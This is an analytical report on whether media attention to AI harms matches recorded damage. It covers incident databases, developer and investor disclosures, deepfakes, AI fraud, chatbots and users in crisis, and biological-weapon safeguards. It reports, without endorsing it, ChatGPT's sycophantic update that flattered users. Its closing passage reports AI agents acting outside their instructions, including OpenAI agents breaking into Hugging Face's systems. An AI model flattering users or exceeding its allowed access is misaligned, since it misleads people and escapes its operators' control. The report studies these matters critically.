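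Trippenbach and colleagues want stronger rules against AI risks, including catastrophic ones, and recommend that campaigners use vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". Kuran and Sunstein call people who use vivid cases this way "availability entrepreneurs", a label that covers both good and bad causes. The advice may work well for winning public support, but a safety team that set its priorities by the resulting coverage would rank harms by how well they work in a campaign. It could neglect both extinction and invoice fraud, because neither makes a moving story about one person.

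### When journalists find what a company missed

There is a good case for letting the news influence a ranking, because reporters can find harms that a company doesn't measure. According to New America, several Facebook employees complained that the company favoured problems it could quantify. At one stage Facebook had no hate speech detection for Hindi or Bengali, so a chart of flagged posts could have shown almost no hate speech in those languages, while a reporter who spoke Bengali could have noticed it without any software.

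Publicity can also tell a company something it didn't know. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public. In other cases, coverage makes a harm the company already knows about harder to ignore. The Haugen documents showed that Facebook staff knew their tools worked poorly in Ethiopia and Myanmar well before reporters published the details. Kuran and Sunstein, who are mostly critical of cascades, accept that cascades can overcome "public torpor" about long-neglected problems.

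How much a team should learn from one news story depends on how likely reporters were to find the case. Suppose a chatbot fault harms either one user a year or 100, and the team initially thinks both are equally likely. If reporters find only one case in 100, a year with exactly one story is about 37 times as likely with 100 victims as with one, so the team should be about 97% sure that it has the larger problem. If reporters find nearly every case, one story indicates one victim, because 100 victims would have produced dozens of stories.

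A single report of a dull harm, such as a small overcharge, can be stronger evidence of a widespread problem than a single report of a spectacular one. But people tend to give the spectacular case more weight because it is the one they remember. A team can correct for this by searching its own records for similar cases when a story appears, and by moving staff only once it has some idea of how many there are.

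A lack of news stories is much weaker evidence, especially in places that reporters seldom cover. Our World in Data's *How many deaths make a natural disaster newsworthy* gives Eisensee and Strömberg's estimate that an African disaster must kill 45 times as many people as a European one to get the same coverage. If coverage of AI harms is even a fraction as skewed, a developer that waits for press reports will hear late about harms to its African users. Its own detection software may also handle those users' languages worst.

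## Do the harms that get attention match the harms on record?

News coverage does more good than damage if it moves staff and money towards the worst harms. Testing whether it does means comparing the attention each harm gets with the damage it causes. Researchers have tried this for AI using what developers write about their models, what academics publish and what companies tell investors. All of them face the same difficulty because the main public records of AI harm come mostly from the news.

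### What developers and researchers worry about

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares three lists of AI risks and incidents. The first comes from model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Developers use these cards to describe a model and its limits. The second is the MIT AI Risk Repository's collection of 967 risks from 43 research and industry frameworks. The third is 869 cases from the AI Incident Database. The model cards date from July 2024 and the incidents from January 2025, so the data are about two years old.

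A language model sorted the entries from the model cards and the database into seven categories. Bias and toxic content made up 27% of the incidents but 44% of the risks developers mentioned. Failures of the system itself, such as errors and bugs, made up 24% of incidents and 37% of developers' mentions. The other five categories got little space on the model cards:

| Harm | Incidents | Researchers' risks | Developers' mentions |
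|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 22% | 17% | 4% |
| Misinformation | 13% | 6% | 10% |
| Privacy and security | 8% | 12% | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 4% | 18% | Under 2% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 2% | 7% | 0.6% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation, probably because these harms depend on human behaviour that is hard to predict.

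The developers' figures come from only 9,668 model cards. About 64,000 cards had a section on risk, but 85% of those sections contained nothing substantive, usually because the developer had left the template blank. The remaining cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks, including copies. If 500 people adapt the same model and paste in its warning about bias, the warning counts 500 times, although perhaps only one person thought about it. Many developers, such as those who share a small model for sorting customer reviews, also have little reason to mention scams or deepfakes.

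The researchers counted named risks, not papers or hours of work. A framework that lists electricity, water and waste separately adds three environmental risks to the count, while one that lists "pollution" adds one. So risks that make up 18% of the list may get much more or less than 18% of researchers' attention.

Rao and colleagues also use the incident database inconsistently as a benchmark. They call it a blind spot when experts mention malicious use less often than it appears in the database, but forward-looking when researchers name socioeconomic harm more than four times as often as it appears there. Their reason is that socioeconomic harm builds up slowly and rarely makes the news. That is a good reason to distrust the low count of slow harms, but it should also make them wary of the high count for deepfakes, which make better news stories.

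### What companies publish and what they tell investors

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, measured attention by counting papers. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, written from January 2020 to March 2025 by staff at five large AI companies and six American universities, and classed 1,178 as research on safety or reliability. They searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight areas where deployed systems could do serious harm, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched, with credit for each paper divided among institutions by their share of its authors. No paper covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

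The 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, most of which aren't about safety. About 16% of the companies' papers, or some 244, were about safety and reliability. If safety papers made up the same share of each of the eight areas at companies as in the whole sample, about 32 of those 244 papers dealt with a high-risk area. That is 13%, which is still small but about three times the headline figure.

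The search could also miss relevant work because its listed terms include "spam" and "phishing" but not "scam", "fraud" or "deepfake", and because the sample favoured research on text models. Papers are also a poor measure of staffing, since an engineer who improves a fraud filter seldom publishes anything about it.

How much attention bias appears to get depends on how attention is measured. On Hugging Face, developers mention it more than any other risk. But Strauss and colleagues found that the leading companies' research had shifted from studying bias to training and testing models before release, leaving most bias research to universities. They blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, although counting papers can't establish the reasons for the shift.

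In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) looked at the attention AI risks get in companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Registered companies must tell investors about any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. The researchers checked whether the companies' filings before or after each of 1,901 AI incidents mentioned that type of risk. For half of the incidents, the filings never did.

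Across all companies, filings to investors covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation, damage to news media and the concentration of power. For example, in November 2024, Google's chatbot, Gemini, told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about the type of risk behind the chatbot's message but not the type that hurt the news sites.

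This is roughly what the rules require, because the filings exist to protect investors. A team would get the same result if it applied ISO's definition of risk only to its own company's objectives. Fraud fits the pattern too. Filings missed 42% of fraud and manipulation cases, and Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the losses usually fall on the victims, while the law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

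Companies can change what they disclose quite quickly. Before 2024, they left out 85% of incidents in which bias or toxic content caused non-economic harm to whole groups, but since then they have left out 3%. For harms to society, the share fell only from 99% to 96%. The study counts a harm as disclosed even if a company covers it in a single general sentence, so companies may have given little thought even to the harms in their filings. The study also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which the researchers linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

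### How the coverage has moved

*Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) traced how the subjects of news reports in the AI Incident Database changed over time. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent from 2015 to 2018. By 2019, journalists were writing more about systems that affect many people at once, such as predictive policing, and in 2023 they turned to ChatGPT and deepfakes. Self-driving cars stayed in the news throughout, but robots largely disappeared from it.

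*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), an article in *TIME*, gives more recent figures. The number of incidents in the database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 passed the total for 2024. Reports of malicious use of AI grew the most, to eight times their 2022 level. Since 2023, deepfake videos have accounted for more incidents than self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025.

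Both growth figures start from 2022. Chen and colleagues noted that the database took in fewer reports that year because of a problem with data collection, not because there were fewer incidents. Unless the editors have since added the missing reports, the 2022 count is too low and the figures overstate the growth in incidents. Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, told *TIME* that the rise also partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

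The fall in reports of discrimination is just as hard to interpret. Companies may have made their systems fairer, or editors may have decided that readers had seen enough stories about biased algorithms.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor of AI incidents and of hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the coverage into 14 themes and finds that some are growing as a share of the total, some are shrinking, and some come and go. A theme's share can shrink even when the amount of coverage it gets stays the same. If reporters write 100 stories about privacy in each of two years, while stories about deepfakes rise from 100 to 300, privacy's share of these stories falls from half to a quarter.

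In a conference talk, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents in its monitor was rising but that their share of all AI news events was stable. This could have happened because harm grew in step with the use of AI, or because newspapers had more reporters writing about AI.

### How a harm gets into a database

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass to enter a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and pass it to somebody who will report it. The database then has to collect the report, and the case has to fit its definition of an incident.

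Small differences at each filter multiply. Suppose a chatbot scandal has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters, and a slow harm has a 50% chance. The scandal would then have a 53% chance of reaching the database and the slow harm a 1.6% chance, so the database would overrepresent such scandals 34-fold relative to slow harms. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone noticing the pattern.

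Harms to children show the same gap. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that its sources probably undercount subtle persuasion and growing dependence on chatbots, because neither produces an event to report. Every case reached the databases through an adult or an institution, such as a journalist, a litigant or a platform, so none includes a child's own account.

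Where a harm happens and who reports on it also affect how much attention it gets. Allmendinger and colleagues say the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Rao and colleagues cite a study by Shaikh and Moran, who found that the partisanship of American news outlets shapes how they cover facial recognition. So outlets may differ more over AI than over causes of death, which three outlets with different politics covered in much the same way.

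The two best-known databases collect their cases differently. Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors check them. By 2026, 123 named people had sent in 84% of all submissions, mostly after reading an article, so the database depends heavily on what those people read. The OECD's monitor is automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models identify incidents and hazards among about 1,000 AI-related news events a day. The system adds articles to an event for only four days, so it may count a lawsuit filed months later as a new incident.

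Incident counts can be misleading. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found eight American entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case was left for 2024 and three for 2025.

They then estimated the harm without relying on the databases, by combining the number of chatbot users with OpenAI's figures on how many users show signs of suicidal planning and how often its models respond badly. They estimated that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Conversations in which people sought this kind of help tripled over the same period, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from 60% to 33% even though the total harm grew.

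These estimates are rough because they assume that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. The true failure rates were also probably lower, since OpenAI measured bad responses on deliberately difficult conversations. Even so, three recorded cases are too few to show much about millions of conversations. A team that relied on the raw count would have thought chatbots were becoming far more dangerous per conversation when they were probably becoming safer.

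Incident counts also don't measure severity or scale. The AI Incident Database has an entry for a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers, and another for an image search in which the first female "CEO" was a Barbie doll. Rao and colleagues count each as one incident in their percentages. An entry can also cover thousands of people, as when it summarises a company's statement about suicidal users. Vei and colleagues ranked incidents by severity, but they still drew those incidents from cases that had made the news.

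### Comparing the news with itself

Because the databases are compiled from news reports, comparing them with news coverage is partly circular. Suppose deepfake scams and wrongful refusals of benefits each hurt 1,000 people. Reporters cover 10% of the scams and 1% of the refusals, so the database lists 100 scams and 10 refusals. The database would match the news perfectly, even though scams were ten times as likely to be covered. A research group that divided its time equally between the two harms would seem to be neglecting scams when compared with the database.

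Incident databases can also influence news coverage. Early in 2026, Atherton wrote on the AI Incident Database's blog that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds", as *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts. The "study" was Atherton's post, which was informal and based largely on news reports. Deepfake fraud may well be that common, but the article added no independent evidence of it.

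### Which findings survive?

One way to test Rao and colleagues' gaps is to ask how skewed the news would have to be to create them. In the database, there are 22 cases of malicious use for every 78 others, a ratio of 0.28. Developers' mentions have a ratio of 4 to 96, or 0.042. If developers had the proportions right, malicious use would have to be 0.28 ÷ 0.042, or about 6.8 times, as likely to get into the database as other harms. The same calculation works for the other gaps:

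| Apparent mistake | Chance of being recorded, relative to other harms, that would explain it | Independent measure needed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers neglect malicious use | 6.8 times as high | Surveys of victims, and complaints to police or banks |
| Researchers neglect malicious use | 1.4 times as high | The same |
| Developers overstate bias | About half as high | Audits comparing a system's results for different groups |
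| Researchers overstate socioeconomic and environmental harm | About a fifth as high | Data on jobs, wages and energy use that separate out AI's part |

The researchers' gap on malicious use means very little, since deepfakes could easily be 1.4 times as newsworthy as other AI harms. The developers' sevenfold gap is harder to attribute to news coverage. Such bias could still explain it, because coverage of causes of death is skewed by far more than a factor of seven, but victims' own reports of losses from AI-assisted fraud also suggest that the problem is large. It's reasonable to conclude that model cards say too little about malicious use, but not that the people who wrote them are best placed to prevent it.

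The other two apparent mistakes may not be mistakes. A biased credit score or a slow loss of jobs could plausibly be a fifth as likely to get into a database as a viral deepfake. The record is weakest on inequality, so the incident counts are poor evidence that researchers worry too much about it. Even a perfect count would not measure how severe each case was.

Allmendinger and colleagues' main result holds up better. The databases surely miss many harms to society, but the study examines what companies disclosed about the harms that were recorded. Missing cases would overturn the result only if companies had warned investors about the unrecorded harms far more often than about the recorded ones, which seems unlikely. To show that companies also neglect these harms in practice, researchers would need to know how many staff work on them.

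Strauss and colleagues' count of papers doesn't depend on incidents either, so it is decent evidence that leading companies publish little about harm from deployed systems. Whether they publish too little depends on how much harm those systems cause, and the companies have the best data on that. Strauss and colleagues propose giving outside researchers protected access to records of how people use the systems and where the systems fail.

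Judging whether a harm is getting worse requires a measure of use as well as a measure of harm. If incidents double while the number of users quadruples, incidents per user have halved. Usage is often impossible to measure. Mengesha and colleagues tried to work out whether deepfake scams and AI-assisted cyberattacks were becoming more harmful for a given level of exposure, but they couldn't classify either one because attackers don't disclose whom they target and many failed attacks go unreported.

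Company figures can't simply replace news coverage as a measure of harm. Counts of banned accounts and child-safety reports rise whenever detection improves, and they mix harm that happened with harm the company prevented, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which develops an index of AI incidents for insurers.

Self-driving cars are the main exception. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report their collisions and the miles they drive, so researchers can calculate a collision rate without relying on journalists. Abraham and colleagues used these records to check what they could learn from 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. After correcting for miles driven and for reporting delays, which averaged 170 days, they still concluded that statistical models alone couldn't determine the risk and that experts had to interpret the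 results.

Newer laws require reports on some other AI harms, but they won't give the public a similar record. Under the EU's AI Act, reports of serious incidents go to the authorities, but no one has to combine or publish them. California's frontier AI law covers only a few developers and the most serious incidents, and it doesn't require public disclosure of those incidents either.

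## In which cases did attention come too early, too late or to the wrong harm?

Police, hotlines, fact-checkers, researchers and AI companies have measured at least part of six AI harms, so the record of these harms doesn't depend on journalists. The six are election deepfakes, sexual deepfakes, fraud, chatbots that respond badly to users in crisis, help with biological weapons, and AI agents that act outside their instructions.

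Each case needs separate judgments about whether attention matched the damage so far and whether it was reasonable given what people knew at the time. These judgments can differ, just as a family may have been right to insure a house that never burned down.

### When prevention looks like a false alarm

A low damage figure is hard to interpret if people worked to keep it low. Suppose the company with the shopping agent expects 1,000 forged payments next year, installs a filter and then records only 50. The filter may have stopped 950 payments, or the forecast may have been 20 times too high. Because the count is 50 in both cases, a manager who wants to save money can call the filter a waste.

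The company can use the filter's log to help tell the two explanations apart. If the filter blocked 900 invoices, it was probably the main reason there were few forged payments. If it blocked five, the forecast was probably wrong, although some criminals may have heard about the filter and not tried. A better check is to look at similar customers who never had the filter. If they also had few forged payments, the filter wasn't the reason.

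### Election deepfakes in 2024

Alarm about election deepfakes came before most of the voting in 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk and warned that AI was amplifying it. The same month, voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact, the street magician who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1.

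Later counts found much less deceptive use of AI in elections than people had feared. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, examined all 78 cases in *WIRED* magazine's database of political uses of AI during the 2024 elections. In 39 of them, nobody was trying to deceive voters. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to read out typed messages. The other 39 were deceptive, but Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a video editor or voice actor could have made something similar without AI for a few hundred dollars at most.

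A total of 78 is surprisingly low for a year of elections around the world, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the database may have gaps. Another list, which started in September 2023, had 133 entries.

During the major elections of 2024, AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that Meta's fact-checkers rated, according to Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024). This figure doesn't start from a list of known deepfakes, but Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, admitted that the company's detection of AI content was imperfect, as Rappler reported. PetaPixel's *Meta Claims AI Content Was Less than 1% of Election Misinformation* (2024) notes that Clegg didn't discuss how many people saw the fakes. One deepfake with ten million views could do more damage than 99 other falsehoods with a thousand views each.

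Prevention could explain part of the low figure. In the month before the American election, Meta's image generator rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of five leading politicians, according to Silicon Republic's *Meta claims AI content made up less than 1pc of election misinformation*. Many of those requests were probably for jokes, but some of the pictures might have misled people. The law may also have deterred some people. The consultant who commissioned the Biden call faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it for promotion, to limit legal and reputational risks.

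Yet most people who wanted to deceive voters didn't need AI, so even a perfect ban on deepfakes would have left most of the deception in place. They could slow down a speech to make a candidate sound drunk, or cut one word out of a video. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a count of American election misinformation in which such "cheap fakes" appeared seven times as often as AI content. In Bangladesh, they were more than 20 times as common. According to a researcher quoted by PolitiFact, two of the biggest falsehoods of the American campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, also spread without AI.

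Election deepfakes therefore got more attention than their damage in 2024 justified, although another researcher told PolitiFact that they did seem to stir up hostility between parties, which a count of false claims wouldn't measure. It was still reasonable to prepare for them in January 2024, because voice cloning had become very cheap and a country can't easily rerun an election. Treating them as the main threat to elections was less reasonable, because similar fears before the 2020 election hadn't come true.

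These counts are two years old and cover only fakes that people could see and report. They can't show how much damage today's video generators might do, or whether a chatbot could change votes in private conversations.

### Sexual deepfakes and AI-made images of child abuse

Kapoor and Narayanan thought the alarm about elections misplaced, but they named sexual images made without consent, and images of child abuse, among the real dangers of AI-generated content. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and gets them taken down, had warned about AI-made ones in October 2023. Hotline counts have risen since then, though by very different amounts:

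| What the hotline counted | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to NCMEC marked "generative AI" | 4,700 | 67,000 | 1.5 million | – |
| Reports to the IWF with realistic AI-made material | – | 193 | 491 | – |
| AI-made images and videos the IWF found | – | About 7,000 | 8,029 | 6,310 (images only) |
| British children's reports of faked sexual images of themselves | – | – | 397 | 420 |

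The largest and most misleading number appeared in July 2025, when the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images "flooding the internet". Amazon had sent 380,000 of them. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that, as Bloomberg journalists discovered six months later, Amazon had scanned its AI training data for known abuse images and ticked the "Generative AI" box whenever it found one. None of Amazon's reports concerned an AI-generated image, so at least 78% of the AI-related reports were about something else.

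Some of Amazon's reports may not have concerned abuse at all. The company used a deliberately broad test that "yields a high percentage of false positives", its spokesperson said in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). By then, a press release for a US Senate bill had cited the *Times* article as evidence that AI-made material was spreading at an alarming rate.

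NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* attributes 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports in 2025 to Amazon and says they contained nothing the police could act on. The largest group of remaining reports, more than 145,000, involved people using AI on an existing abuse file. Another 133,000 didn't include enough information to show how AI was involved. Only about 7,000 clearly concerned users who had made or kept AI-generated abuse material.

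But 7,000 understates the problem. NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 of the images and videos they received from 2023 to 2025 as AI-generated, while the companies that sent in the reports had labelled just over 11,000. The same reporting form therefore led to both an overcount and an undercount. NCMEC also identified more than 275 children as direct victims of AI-made material in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

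The IWF's figures are smaller but more reliable, because its analysts look at each image. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) records a rise in AI-made videos from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. Images and videos together rose by only 14%, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), which implies that still images fell by about a third. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the IWF found 40% more images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. That rise looks steeper than it is because 2025 was a low year for still images, but it is still large, since the half-year figure is about nine-tenths of the total for all of 2024.

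AI-made material remains a small part of what the hotlines see. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) reports 491 cases for 2025. The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of all kinds that year, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), so about one in 600 involved AI-made material.

Prevention is unlikely to be the main reason the share is so low. AI developers can filter requests to their own models, but offenders also adapt freely available models and run them on their own computers, where no filter applies. More worryingly, analysts may be missing some of the material. The IWF says its experts can often tell that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the child and know that the event never happened. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the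 UK* points out that some of the fakes British children reported may have been made with ordinary editing software, so that count may overstate the use of AI.

The Grok episode was faster and much more public. On 29 December 2025, the social network X began letting users alter photos of real people with its chatbot, Grok, including by removing their clothes. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and restricted it further on 14 January, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in photos after that.

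The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of Grok's posts, about 41% of the total, sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that 65%, or about three million, sexualised men, women or children. Its estimate of 23,000 such images of children was based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could have made it a fifth too high or too low.

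The center also used a broad definition that included people in swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* says the center didn't look at the original photos or establish who had consented. The number of people Grok undressed against their will was therefore smaller than three million, but it would still be large after any plausible correction.

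For AI-made child abuse images, the early warnings were right about the direction of the trend, and the later headlines were about the right harm but used a badly inflated number. Attention to Grok came too late. Public outrage pushed X to act, but by then Grok had been producing about 270,000 sexualised images a day. X had less excuse than people who made forecasts about elections, because "nudify" apps already existed and the company could have tested the feature on a few photos before releasing it.

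### AI-assisted fraud

In December 2024, the FBI publicly warned that criminals were using generative AI for fraud, but it started counting the cases only in 2025. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893 million. The complaints were 2.2% of all those made to its internet crime centre, and the losses were 4.3% of the $20.9 billion reported. The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average.

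| Type of fraud | All losses in 2025 | AI-related losses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Fake business emails | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and family emergencies | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |

SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". Many victims never report a fraud, and many who do can't tell that AI was involved. The low share for business emails supports this. A chatbot can write a convincing message that appears to come from a company's chief executive, but nothing in the message shows the victim that AI wrote it. A fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment is much easier to recognise as AI, at least afterwards.

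The count may also be too high. The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI at all, so a victim who put money into a fake "AI trading" fund could be counted even if people wrote every message. The breakdown by type of crime adds up to only 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, which leaves out 40% of the complaints and $95 million of the losses.

The FBI argues that the gap between AI-related investment losses and all investment losses shows that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. That may be true, but the gap would look the same if most investment scams used no AI. Interviews with a random sample of victims, or records seized from scammers, would be better evidence.

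AI also didn't cause all the losses from frauds that involved it, because most of these scams existed before chatbots. Suppose AI played a part in half of all investment fraud, or $4.3 billion, and increased the scammers' takings from those frauds by a tenth. AI would then have added about $390 million to the losses. The FBI would have missed most of the scams that used AI and still have overstated the losses it caused.

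Prevention doesn't explain the low AI share very well, since total losses rose by 26% in a year. The FBI does estimate that one operation against cryptocurrency investment scams has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024, but that kind of work protects victims whether or not the scammer used AI. AI developers have also banned scammers' accounts, but some of those scammers may have switched to other chatbots.

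Attention to AI fraud seems to have gone to the right harm but often to the wrong part of it. "Distress" scams that make memorable stories, such as a grandchild's cloned voice begging for bail money, accounted for just over $5 million in reported losses, less than 1% of the AI-related total. Investment scams accounted for 71%. Complaint counts also understate the harm to older people, since people over 60 filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but reported 39% of the losses.

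The delay in counting is harder to excuse. It was reasonable not to know in 2023 how much AI would help scammers, but adding a question about AI to a complaint form takes little work. Because nobody asked it earlier, there is only one year of data, and a safety team can't tell from it whether the problem is growing.

### Chatbots and users in crisis

In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Coverage increased greatly in August 2025, when the parents of a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI over his death. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged users' suicidal plans or delusions.

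OpenAI had received a clear warning that spring, when an update released on 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had made more use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The results of its standard tests looked good, and users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update.

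The mistake was in measurement rather than ranking, because OpenAI didn't track sycophancy when it compared the new model with the old one. The only sign of the problem was the testers' unease, and the company gave that less weight than its measurements of other qualities. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if the evidence was a matter of judgement.

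Six months later, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many users were in trouble. In a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Another 0.15% seemed unusually attached to the chatbot.

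The figures measure how many people in distress used ChatGPT, not how many it harmed. ChatGPT has so many users that many would be suicidal in any week even if it had no effect on them, and some may have found it helpful. To count the deaths chatbots caused, researchers would have to know what would have happened to the same people without one. The lawsuits contain detailed evidence about individual users but can't provide that comparison.

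Even so, if ChatGPT responded dangerously to only 1% of the people with signs of suicidal planning, that would be 12,000 people a week. Mengesha and colleagues estimated a rate far above 1%, though their estimate is probably too high.

OpenAI improved quickly once it concentrated on the problem. On its hardest test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of acceptable answers rose from 77% to 91% between two versions of GPT-5, cutting failures by more than half. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies to its standard tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm.

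OpenAI's attention came too late, given both the damage and what the company already knew. If a few months of work could remove more than half of the failures on a test, the marginal benefit of that work had been high all along. A month before the faulty update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published research on emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Yet at one stage OpenAI's investigators weren't looking for users in distress.

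### Help with biological weapons

Developers acted on the risk of biological weapons before there was any damage to count. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical education make such weapons. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached the High threshold in biology. Both companies called these steps precautions and said they hadn't established that the models were that dangerous.

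*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial from that summer that tested models of the same generation. In a real laboratory, 153 novices were randomly assigned either to use AI models or to rely on the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group finished the core set of tasks, a difference of roughly one person. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but these differences could all have been due to chance.

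The trial is the best evidence on how much those models could help novices, and it counts against the idea that they had made novices dangerous. Models were doing very well on written biology tests, so the result also suggests that such tests overstate how much models help with practical work. But so few people finished the tasks that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. When the researchers combined the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have modestly lowered the chance of success or considerably raised it.

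The result is also out of date for current models. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached the higher threshold, which covers new ones. These models might help a beginner much more than 2025 models, but the trial can't show whether they do.

There is no public record of a death from a biological weapon made with AI's help. Safeguards may be part of the reason, but biological attacks were extremely rare before chatbots, so a few years without one are weak evidence about whether AI has raised the risk. Suppose the chance of a serious attack used to be 2% a year and AI has doubled it to 4%. The chance of seeing no attack for three years would fall only from 94% to 88%. A team that waited for recorded harm before deciding whether the risk had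 risen could wait for decades, or find out only when an outbreak happened.

Biological weapons have had far more of developers' attention than any of the other five harms, relative to the damage each has caused so far. That attention was still reasonable, because a company can't withdraw a pathogen the way OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic chatbot. The trial does suggest that the companies added their safeguards before a typical novice could get much practical help. The safeguards took staff from other work and probably blocked some legitimate questions from biologists, but adding them a year late could have been far more harmful than adding them a year early.

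### Agents that act outside their instructions

Researchers had written for years about AI systems that might act against their operators' wishes. Public attention rose in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

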